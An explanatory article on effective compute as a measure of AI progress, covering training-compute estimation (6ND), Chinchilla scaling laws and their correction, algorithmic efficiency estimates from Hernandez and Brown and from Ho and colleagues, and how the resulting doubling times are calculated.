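# Effective compute: measuring AI progress by training compute and algorithmic efficiency

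## Training compute, scaling laws and orders of magnitude

Effective compute measures progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by multiplying the amount of arithmetic used to train a model by a factor for how much training methods have improved. If a developer uses ten times as much arithmetic as before, with new methods that need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen twentyfold. Analysts use the measure to explain why language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, improved so quickly after about 2019, and to project how much further they might improve. Both uses depend on estimates of the arithmetic and of the improvement in methods. The arithmetic is easier to estimate, because for many models analysts can calculate it from two published numbers with a simple multiplication.

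### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. (FLOP/s, with a stroke, is a speed, and it is the figure that chip makers advertise.)

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, and N is the number of parameters. The model learns from text split into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. At each token, the model predicts the next one. The training program compares this prediction with the real text and calculates how to adjust every parameter to make the prediction slightly better.

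The usual estimate of training compute, C, is

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study by researchers mostly at the AI company OpenAI. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which takes 2N FLOP per token. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, another 4N, for a total of about 6N per token.

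OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, makes a convenient example, with about 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

The paper that introduced the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 3.14 × 10²³, from an unrounded 174.6 billion parameters.

The formula 6ND leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This omission hardly matters for models of GPT-3's generation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reports detailed operation counts for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, with totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The omission grows with the length of text that a model takes in at once, so the formula is less reliable for training on very long documents.

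Many recent models also have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. For these models, N has to mean the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts them this way. Its table of open models also shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, comes out at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times GPT-3's total, though it is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size.

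### Loss, and the formula that predicts it

Researchers need a measure of performance to study the effect of training compute, and the simplest is loss. For each token in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token when predicting what came next. The loss is the average of these values over all tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of about 2.3.

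Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along smooth curves as models, datasets and compute grow, over more than six orders of magnitude. Such a fitted curve is a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues, at the laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 models and fitted the version that most later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure of the next word in "yesterday I had lunch with". A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Both penalties shrink slowly as N and D grow. With α near 0.35, a model must be about seven times as large to halve the parameter penalty.

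The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the original graphs, refitted the formula and got a clearly better match. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper had added to the error.

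| Constant | Belongs to | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | size penalty | 406.4 | 482 |
| α | size penalty | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | data penalty | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | data penalty | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Even the corrected constants are imprecise (the standard error on B is about 1,300), and they are specific to DeepMind's text and tokenization, so they cannot give GPT-3's real loss. They do suggest that GPT-3 was trained on too little data for its size. With the corrected values, a model with its size and data has a total loss of 2.01, including a size penalty of about 0.06 and a data penalty of about 0.13.

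### Compute-optimal training

Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to train a larger model on less text. The compute-optimal choice is the pair of N and D that gives the lowest loss for that budget. For GPT-3's budget, the corrected formula puts this optimum at about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The two penalties are then nearly equal, at 0.09 and 0.08, and the loss is 1.99.

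OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 that way, and the best guidance of the time recommended otherwise. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues summarise this as advice that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Their own experiments put both exponents near 0.5, which means increasing model size and text by a factor of about 3.2 each. In practice, this is roughly 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

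They tested the claim directly. DeepMind already had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The team spent about the same compute on Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better on nearly everything else they tried. This is only one pair of large models, and the two also differed in a few smaller training details, but the result changed how the field trained its models. (A change of recipe that gets more from the same arithmetic is also a gain in algorithmic efficiency, the other half of effective compute.)

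Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the updates to the model smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short training look worse than it is. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives a different explanation, which is that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, out of their parameter counts. That table is a negligible share of a large model, but their models ran from 1.5 billion parameters down to under a thousand, and it is a large share of the smallest ones. When Pearce and Song took DeepMind's formula, dropped the embeddings and restricted it to the same small sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five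 tiny models of their own and found that changing only whether embeddings were counted moved the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74, while changing the schedule moved it much less.

That looks like the better explanation, though the trained models were very small and textbooks have not settled on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the discrepancy to Kaplan's team extrapolating from the early part of training. Whichever explanation is right, a curve that fitted small models well extrapolated poorly to large ones.

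The corrected constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues imply training on about 20 tokens per parameter, where the original constants imply about 70. The lower figure agrees with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla and with the DeepMind team's two other estimation methods.

"Compute-optimal" also refers only to reaching the lowest loss for a given training budget, and ignores what the model costs to run afterwards. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained far past the optimum, because each answer costs less to generate. Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter. This wastes training compute by the compute-optimal standard, but readers can't tell from the training compute figure alone that the developer did it on purpose.

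### Orders of magnitude

Writers on AI progress quote growth in three ways: as a factor per year, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. The conversions are short. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

OOMs per year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 / log₁₀ g ≈ 3.6 / (OOMs per year)

| Factor per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time |
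|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.18 | 20.5 months |
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 3.2× | 0.5 | 7.2 months |
| 5× | 0.7 | 5.2 months |
| 10× | 1.0 | 3.6 months |

OOMs are convenient because growth from different sources can be added instead of multiplied. If compute grows by half an OOM in a year and better methods add another half, effective compute grows by one OOM, or tenfold. But OOMs also make small differences in growth rates easy to overlook. Over five years, growth of 0.5 OOMs a year multiplies effective compute by about 300, while growth of 0.7 OOMs a year multiplies it by about 3,000.

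### How outsiders estimate training compute

Most public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch AI records the developer's figure if there is one. Otherwise, its analysts prefer to calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data, as with GPT-3 above. When those sizes are unknown, they use the hardware instead. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to these methods, they multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and its utilisation, which is the fraction of that peak the run achieved. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50% for large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

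The guide uses ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, as an example. OpenAI had said that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimated training compute is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

If even the hardware is unknown, analysts can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, based on how much compute other models needed to do equally well. This is the weakest method, and using it to study how compute affects test scores would be circular, so Epoch AI recommends leaving such estimates out of those studies.

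The database grades each entry by how far off it might be. At 90% confidence, a "confident" figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. GPT-4, the OpenAI model discussed in most arguments about effective compute, is rated speculative because its estimate depends on secondhand reports of the chips and the training time. The figures cover only the final version of a system, not the experiments and abandoned runs that led up to it.

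### How fast it has grown

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×), according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That is 0.7 OOMs a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold over that period. For notable AI models of every kind, Epoch AI finds similar growth of 4.4× a year since 2010.

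Developers have increased training compute by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Epoch AI has checked that these trends, multiplied together, agree with the growth it measures directly. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, while computing power per dollar has risen by about half each year since 2023. The two figures may not cover quite the same years, but together they imply growth of about 5× a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, more than three quarters of that growth would come from higher spending.

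Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Its successor, Grok 4, was the largest training run with a public estimate as of mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's training compute.

The restriction to models with a public estimate matters because frontier companies have largely stopped publishing the figures needed to estimate training compute. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are now released without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and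 that training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists six companies that scored zero on basic facts about the model itself, such as its size: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

If a developer doesn't disclose a model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), outsiders can't use 6ND and have to estimate training compute from hardware or test scores. The estimated growth rate is still fairly reliable, because it is based on many models over several years and errors in individual estimates partly cancel. Comparisons between two particular models are less reliable. The 90% range on a speculative estimate spans three orders of magnitude, which is more than four years of growth at the current rate.

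## What effective compute means and where the idea came from

The two factors in effective compute are training compute and a measure of how much better one training method is than another. The second has no obvious unit. One new method might add ten points to a model's score on a mathematics test while another lowers its loss by 2%, and it is hard to tell which is the bigger advance. Researchers therefore measure an improvement by how much more training compute the old method would have needed to do as well as the new one.

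### The definition

Suppose an old method reaches a certain performance with training compute C, and a new method reaches the same performance with C/g. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is then g, and a run of the new method with training compute C has

effective compute = g × C

in units of the old method. "Method" means everything about the training except the amount of arithmetic, such as the design of the model, the rule that adjusts its parameters and the balance between parameters and text. Many analysts include better training data as well.

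For example, suppose the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²³, so g = 4. If a developer trains a model with the new method using 10²⁴ FLOP, that run has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the old method would have needed about that much to produce an equally good model.

That last step is correct only if g is still 4 at higher performance. The comparison gave g = 4 at the performance the old method reaches with 10²⁴ FLOP. The new run performs better than that, and the gain there might be larger or smaller. Usually nobody has trained the old method with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to find out.

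The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They take a model trained with compute C, add an improvement and measure the new performance, then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match it. The gain is C′/C. If the gain is the same at every scale, this gives the same number as measuring how much less compute the improved method needs to match the original performance. Davidson and colleagues also require compute-optimal training throughout, because comparing a new method with an old model that had a poor balance of parameters and text would make the method look better than it is.

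*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) does the same calculation on a small scale. An optimizer is the rule for updating a model's parameters, and the batch size is how much text the model processes between updates. For each optimizer, the researchers fitted a curve of loss against training compute to seven runs with the same batch size. For each run with a larger batch, they found the compute at which the curve reaches the same loss and divided it by the compute the run used. A ratio below one means that training with the larger batch took more compute to reach the same loss.

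### Why a fourfold gain barely changes the loss

Epoch AI explains the definition with a graph. The horizontal axis is training compute on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis is capability. The old method is a rising line, and the new method is the same line shifted to the left. For g = 4, the shift is log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude.

The horizontal distance between the lines at a fixed height shows how much compute the new method saves, and the vertical distance at a fixed amount of compute shows how much more capable the new model is. Moving right from a new-method run's point on the new line to the old line gives the run's effective compute, g × C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study of capability scores, uses both distances as measures of algorithmic progress.

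The same advance can look large when measured in compute and small when measured in loss. Suppose loss is proportional to C^−0.05, so it falls slowly as training compute C grows. A fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency then multiplies the loss at fixed compute by 4^−0.05, or about 0.933. A developer could use that gain to reach the same loss with a quarter of the compute, or to lower the loss by about 7% with the same compute.

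The reason is that the curve is so flat. If the loss exponent is a, then

g = (old loss / new loss)^(1/a)

With a = 0.05, the power is 20, so a 1% fall in loss counts as a 22% gain in compute, and halving the loss would count as about a millionfold gain. An error of 1% in measuring the loss likewise shifts the estimated gain by about 22%.

The percentage fall in loss also depends on the scaling law. In the corrected formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which includes the unavoidable loss, four times GPT-3's training compute would lower the loss of a compute-optimal model by only 2%, from 1.99 to about 1.95. A small percentage fall in loss is therefore poor evidence that an advance was small, and users may not notice much difference from a large compute-equivalent gain.

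### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying training compute by a single number requires a shared measure of performance, a named reference method, parallel lines on the graph, and gains that researchers can separate and multiply together. Later evidence is relevant to all four conditions.

The estimated gain can depend heavily on how performance is measured. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this training produced a gain of more than 3,900× at following instructions, more than 130× on some other language tests, and none on many others. This is an extreme case, because the extra training aimed at one skill, whereas additional training compute tends to help with most tasks. Loss is a more general measure, but researchers can't directly compare the losses of two models that split text into tokens differently.

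The choice of reference method matters just as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares one series of growing mixture-of-experts models with two references. The gain grows by about 63% a year when the reference is LSTMs, an older kind of language model, but stays at 2× when it is ordinary transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The optimizer study handles this by reporting results against two kinds of reference. Comparing an optimizer with its own curve shows how much efficiency it loses as the batch grows, while comparing every optimizer with one common curve shows which is the most efficient.

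If the lines are not parallel, the gain depends on how much compute the developer uses. Gundlach and colleagues found this dependence for the change from LSTMs to transformers, but hardly any for the later changes they tested.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested the usual assumption that efficiency gains multiply, so that one improvement that doubles efficiency and another that triples it together give a sixfold gain. They reversed improvements in small models, first one at a time and then together. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. For four changes to transformers since 2017, the product was 3.55× and the measured total was 1.33×.

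They suggest this happens because the parts of a method suit one another. They compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. That test would exaggerate how much engine improvements contributed to the progress of cars. The measured totals are rough, because Gundlach and colleagues got 5.9× and 2.7× when they read them from individual training runs instead of fitted curves, but both are still lower than the products. Multiplying the published gains from a list of improvements will therefore probably overestimate the total, and comparing a complete old method with a complete new one is safer.

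### The first estimate

Researchers were comparing software progress with hardware progress well before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. In a 2012 comparison, Bixby ran successive releases of commercial optimisation software on the same hardware, using 1,892 planning problems from industry and universities. The software became about 500,000 times faster over 20 years, doubling in speed every 13 months, while hardware improved by a factor of roughly 1,500. As head of the software company Gurobi, Bixby had a commercial reason to show fast progress. Katja Grace surveyed areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation in 2013 and found slower progress, with gains from algorithms about 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

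*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did the same for machine learning by holding performance fixed and measuring how much the training compute needed to reach it had fallen. Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, noted that the field usually reported progress as record scores, which reflect both better methods and larger budgets.

They chose image classification on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million training images. They fixed the performance level at that of AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. In their own training run, AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the right label was among its five best guesses, was 79.1%.

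Hernandez and Brown then trained about fifteen later designs, mostly using open-source code with its recommended settings. For each one, they multiplied the arithmetic per image by the number of images in the collection and the number of passes through it that the model needed to match AlexNet. For EfficientNet-b0, the most recent design, they got the training figures from its developers.

The table lists each model that set a new record for efficiency. A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

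| Model | Year | Compute to match AlexNet (teraflop/s-days) | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from less arithmetic per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 0.71 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 0.28 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 0.15 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 0.12 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 0.069 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

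Training AlexNet took 90 passes through the images. EfficientNet-b0 took four, with about half as much arithmetic per image, so it needed 44 times less training compute. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, a fall of 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law at its original rate would have improved hardware 11-fold.

Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that the figure of 44 depends on several choices in the experiment. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes, and stopping it there would have made the gain 30×. They also had to change the learning-rate schedule for the newer models. Under the standard schedule, many of them matched AlexNet at exactly the 31st pass, when the learning rate suddenly dropped. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. More tuning could have raised it further,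 because developers had designed the newer models to reach a high final accuracy, and only AlexNet was well tuned to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In translation from English to French, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. In the game of Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero about a year later with 8 times less compute. But Hernandez and Brown had only a few such comparisons, and the game results covered short periods and came from single research groups, so they aren't enough to establish a general rate of improvement.

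### A 7.5-million-fold increase

In the same paper, Hernandez and Brown combined the efficiency trend with an earlier OpenAI estimate of training compute. That estimate, by Dario Amodei and Hernandez in 2018, was that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over that period the efficiency gain was 25×, because EfficientNet did not appear until 2019. They multiplied the two:

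300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

Growth in training compute contributed 5.5 orders of magnitude and better methods contributed 1.4, about a fifth of the total of 6.9.

Hernandez and Brown defined the product as the compute it would take to reach the capabilities of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012. Scaling up could include more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new methods. They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped that definition because nobody could observe the answer.

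OpenAI, in a post that accompanied the paper, compared the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation. A fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, so a raw comparison of the two years is misleading. In this analogy, the reference method is the base year. (Inflation makes a dollar buy less over time, while better methods make a FLOP buy more.)

The figure of 7.5 million is much less certain than the figure of 44. It multiplies 300,000, which is for the largest training runs of the period, by 25, which is for small image classifiers reaching a standard set in 2012. The product is right only if the largest runs gained as much from better methods as the small classifiers did. Hernandez and Brown called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

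Hernandez and Brown also thought that 25 was probably too low. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out gains from the methods that made AlexNet possible. Before a capability exists, better methods may reduce the compute it would need from an infeasible amount to a large but feasible one. Nobody records that saving because nobody ran the infeasible version. They suggested that such new capabilities might represent a gain of 100× or more, which seems plausible, but they didn't measure it.

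### The choice of accuracy

Hernandez and Brown's choice of AlexNet's accuracy as the target also affected the rate they found. Erdil and Besiroglu raised this objection in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), a study for Epoch AI. An old model can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so newer methods appear to save little. With a hard target, the old model might need unlimited compute, and newer methods then appear to explain nearly all of the progress.

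Erdil and Besiroglu illustrated this by estimating the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's single best guess. The last column converts their results into annual factors.

| Top-1 accuracy | Time for the required compute to halve | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
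| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The halving times differ by a factor of more than ten, which is why Epoch AI warns that the measured pace can vary about tenfold with the threshold. Almost all of that spread comes from the last row. Between the 60% and 84% thresholds, the halving time falls by less than a third. Few models could reach 88% by 2022, so the final estimate is probably based on a handful of models released close together, which makes a 250,000-fold annual improvement hard to trust. The objection is therefore most serious for capabilities that only the newest models have, which are the ones people most want to know about.

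The choice of data can also change the estimated rate by a factor of two, even when the accuracy target is nearly the same. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63%, close to the easiest level in the table, yet the halving time at that level is less than half of the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. The two studies used different models. Hernandez and Brown also retrained old designs with modern code, while Erdil and Besiroglu used the results that developers had originally published.

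Hernandez and Brown had briefly checked a second, higher performance level, that of the 2015 model ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months. Checking only one more level provides limited reassurance.

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a threshold by fitting a single formula to the accuracies of more than a hundred models, with terms for training compute, the number of training images and the year. They estimated that the compute required to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The interval includes the other study's estimate of 16 months, so the two results are statistically compatible. The formula assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, and they say their data could not show whether this was true.

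### Spending, chip prices, running costs and capability scores

Several other measures of AI progress overlap with effective compute. Its relation to money is

effective compute = dollars spent on computing × FLOP per dollar × g

Spending can rise without any technical progress. FLOP per dollar, the hardware's price-performance, improves when chips get better or cheaper. Only g reflects the training method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments could monitor AI training, illustrates the difference with Nvidia's H100 chip. If algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024.

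The price of training a model can fall much faster than the compute it requires. Hernandez and Brown describe DawnBench, a public competition in which the cost of training an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The training compute needed for that accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years. Contestants also benefited from newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and programs that kept the chips busier. Some software improvements, such as FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention, lower the price by saving time and energy without changing the number of operations, so a measure based on FLOP doesn't include these savings.

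Effective compute also leaves out inference cost, the cost of running a finished model. Hernandez and Brown found that the arithmetic needed to classify an image at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years, a similar pace to the fall in training compute. But a method can reduce one while increasing the other. In one case that Davidson and colleagues analysed, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a second model picked the best. This gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26× for about 0.05% more training compute, but raised the cost of each answer about 200-fold.

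Capability indexes combine a model's scores on many tests into one number. On Epoch AI's graph, such an index goes on the vertical axis, and effective compute is a distance along the horizontal axis. If a new model scores ten points higher than the last, an analyst can't tell from the index alone whether its developer used more compute or a better method. To convert the points into compute, the analyst needs the old method's line on the graph, and has to extend it if nobody has used that method to reach the new score. Distilled models make the conversion harder still. They reach a given score with little training compute because they learn from a larger model's outputs, but distillation doesn't let a developer surpass the best model it has already trained.

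## Estimating algorithmic efficiency from the losses of past models

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress by retraining old image classifiers until each matched AlexNet. Large language models cost too much to retrain this way. Researchers can instead collect published results and use statistics to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. This approach produced the frequently quoted estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

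### A formula for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu developed the method on ImageNet. Their formula for top-1 accuracy is

accuracy = σ(u) × σ(v)

u = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

v = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The variables u and v stand for effective compute and effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The formula expresses compute and images as multiples of AlexNet's, so for AlexNet every term after the first in each line is zero. The predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the actual 63%. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

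The rate of progress comes from the ratio of two coefficients. Each year adds 0.159 to u. To get the same increase from extra compute, a developer would have to raise ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154 = 1.03, which means using 2.8 times as much compute. Better methods therefore double effective compute about every eight months. The nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu report is an average over many refits to random resamples of their data (bootstrapping), which also produced their wide interval.

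The estimates show no clear sign that newer methods make better use of data. The coefficient for improvement in data efficiency is 0.019 a year, but the interval around it includes zero.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the total improvement came from methods. The answer depends on the order in which the factors are changed. If an analyst turns AlexNet into a later model one factor at a time, extra compute may appear to help more when it is added after the better method than before it. They therefore used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

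Better methods account for 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a model from a few years later, but only 25% of the improvement between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, a much larger model. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that methods and compute had been roughly equally important overall, with methods mattering more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

### The same method for text

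Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied this approach to language models published between 2012 and 2023. They gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The results all come from three standard test texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank.

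Papers usually report results on these texts as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Ho and colleagues also needed each model's publication date, parameter count and amount of training data, which were all available for only about 231 models. They left out distilled models and a few other kinds that they expected to scale differently. They also used at most three models from each paper, which excluded about 50 more, to keep a few long papers from dominating the result.

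They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the real number of parameters N and tokens D with effective ones:

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference date. If n is positive, a model published later performs as if it had more parameters than it has, and if d is positive, it performs as if it had trained on more text. Ho and colleagues call the result an augmented scaling law. They fitted separate values of A and B for each of the three test texts, but used the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. In the main version, they set E, the unavoidable loss, to zero because they could not estimate it from their data.

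Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff, and its growth rate is n + d. Growth rates add, so doubling times combine like this:

T_N = ln 2 / n

T_D = ln 2 / d

T = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^−1

T_N, T_D and T are the doubling times of effective parameters, effective data and effective compute. They reflect only better methods, not growth in the real N and D.

In the published fit, α is 0.068 for parameters, and better methods shrink the parameter penalty by a further 0.004 a year on a logarithmic scale. Dividing 0.004 by 0.068 gives n = 0.06, so effective parameters double only about every 12 years. For data, β is 0.040 and the yearly improvement is 0.036, so d = 0.9 and effective data doubles every 9.2 months. The formula for T then gives 8.7 months. The reported figure is 8.4 months, the median over resampled datasets, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

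Converted to annual factors, algorithmic efficiency grew 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

In this example nearly all of the progress comes from better use of data, the opposite of what Erdil and Besiroglu found for images. This split is uncertain, because neither of the two yearly improvements is statistically significant on its own. Resampled datasets that give a higher value for one tend to give a lower value for the other, so the total varies much less than either one. In a later newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, writes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters.

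### How much the answer depends on the formula

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their formula. They repeatedly fitted each version to all the models except one, and checked how well it predicted the loss of the model they had left out. The version they preferred explained about 91% of the variation in these tests.

| Version | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
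| Ten best formulas pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Balance of parameters and data kept compute-optimal | 8.6 | 4.5 to 14.5 |
| Unavoidable loss included | 8.8 | 4.2 to 18.7 |
| Adjustment for the size of the vocabulary | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| Adjustment for similarity of models from one paper | 8.1 | 2.9 to 13.8 |
| Repeated passes through the data counted, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |

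Most of the central estimates are close to eight months. The exception is the last row, which excludes about 90 models because their papers don't give the number of passes. When Ho and colleagues assumed a single pass for those models, they got 9.1 months.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every row uses the same collection of published models and treats publication date as the only measure of how good a method is. The fits also don't establish whether gains are the same at every scale. Versions that let the exponents α and β differ between designs or change over time, so that newer methods could gain more at larger scales, predicted the results almost as well as the preferred version.

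Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress changed, by allowing one rate before a cutoff year and another after it. For each cutoff from 2016 to 2020, progress was faster afterwards, but the difference was large only for the 2017 cutoff. They don't consider this strong evidence of an acceleration, and their data are too sparse to rule out a moderate one.

### Checking the 22,000-fold gain

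Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods improved performance from 2014 to 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. They extrapolated this figure from the doubling time, but it doesn't quite follow from the 8.4 months they report.

Nine years is 108 months, or 12.9 doublings at 8.4 months each, which multiplies to a factor of about 7,400. A factor of 22,000 would require a doubling time of 7.5 months.

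| Doubling time | Growth over nine years |
|---|---|
| 4.5 months (fast end of the interval) | 17 million× |
| 7.5 months | 22,000× |
| 7.8 months (ten best formulas pooled) | 15,000× |
| 8.4 months (preferred formula) | 7,400× |
| 14.3 months (slow end of the interval) | 190× |

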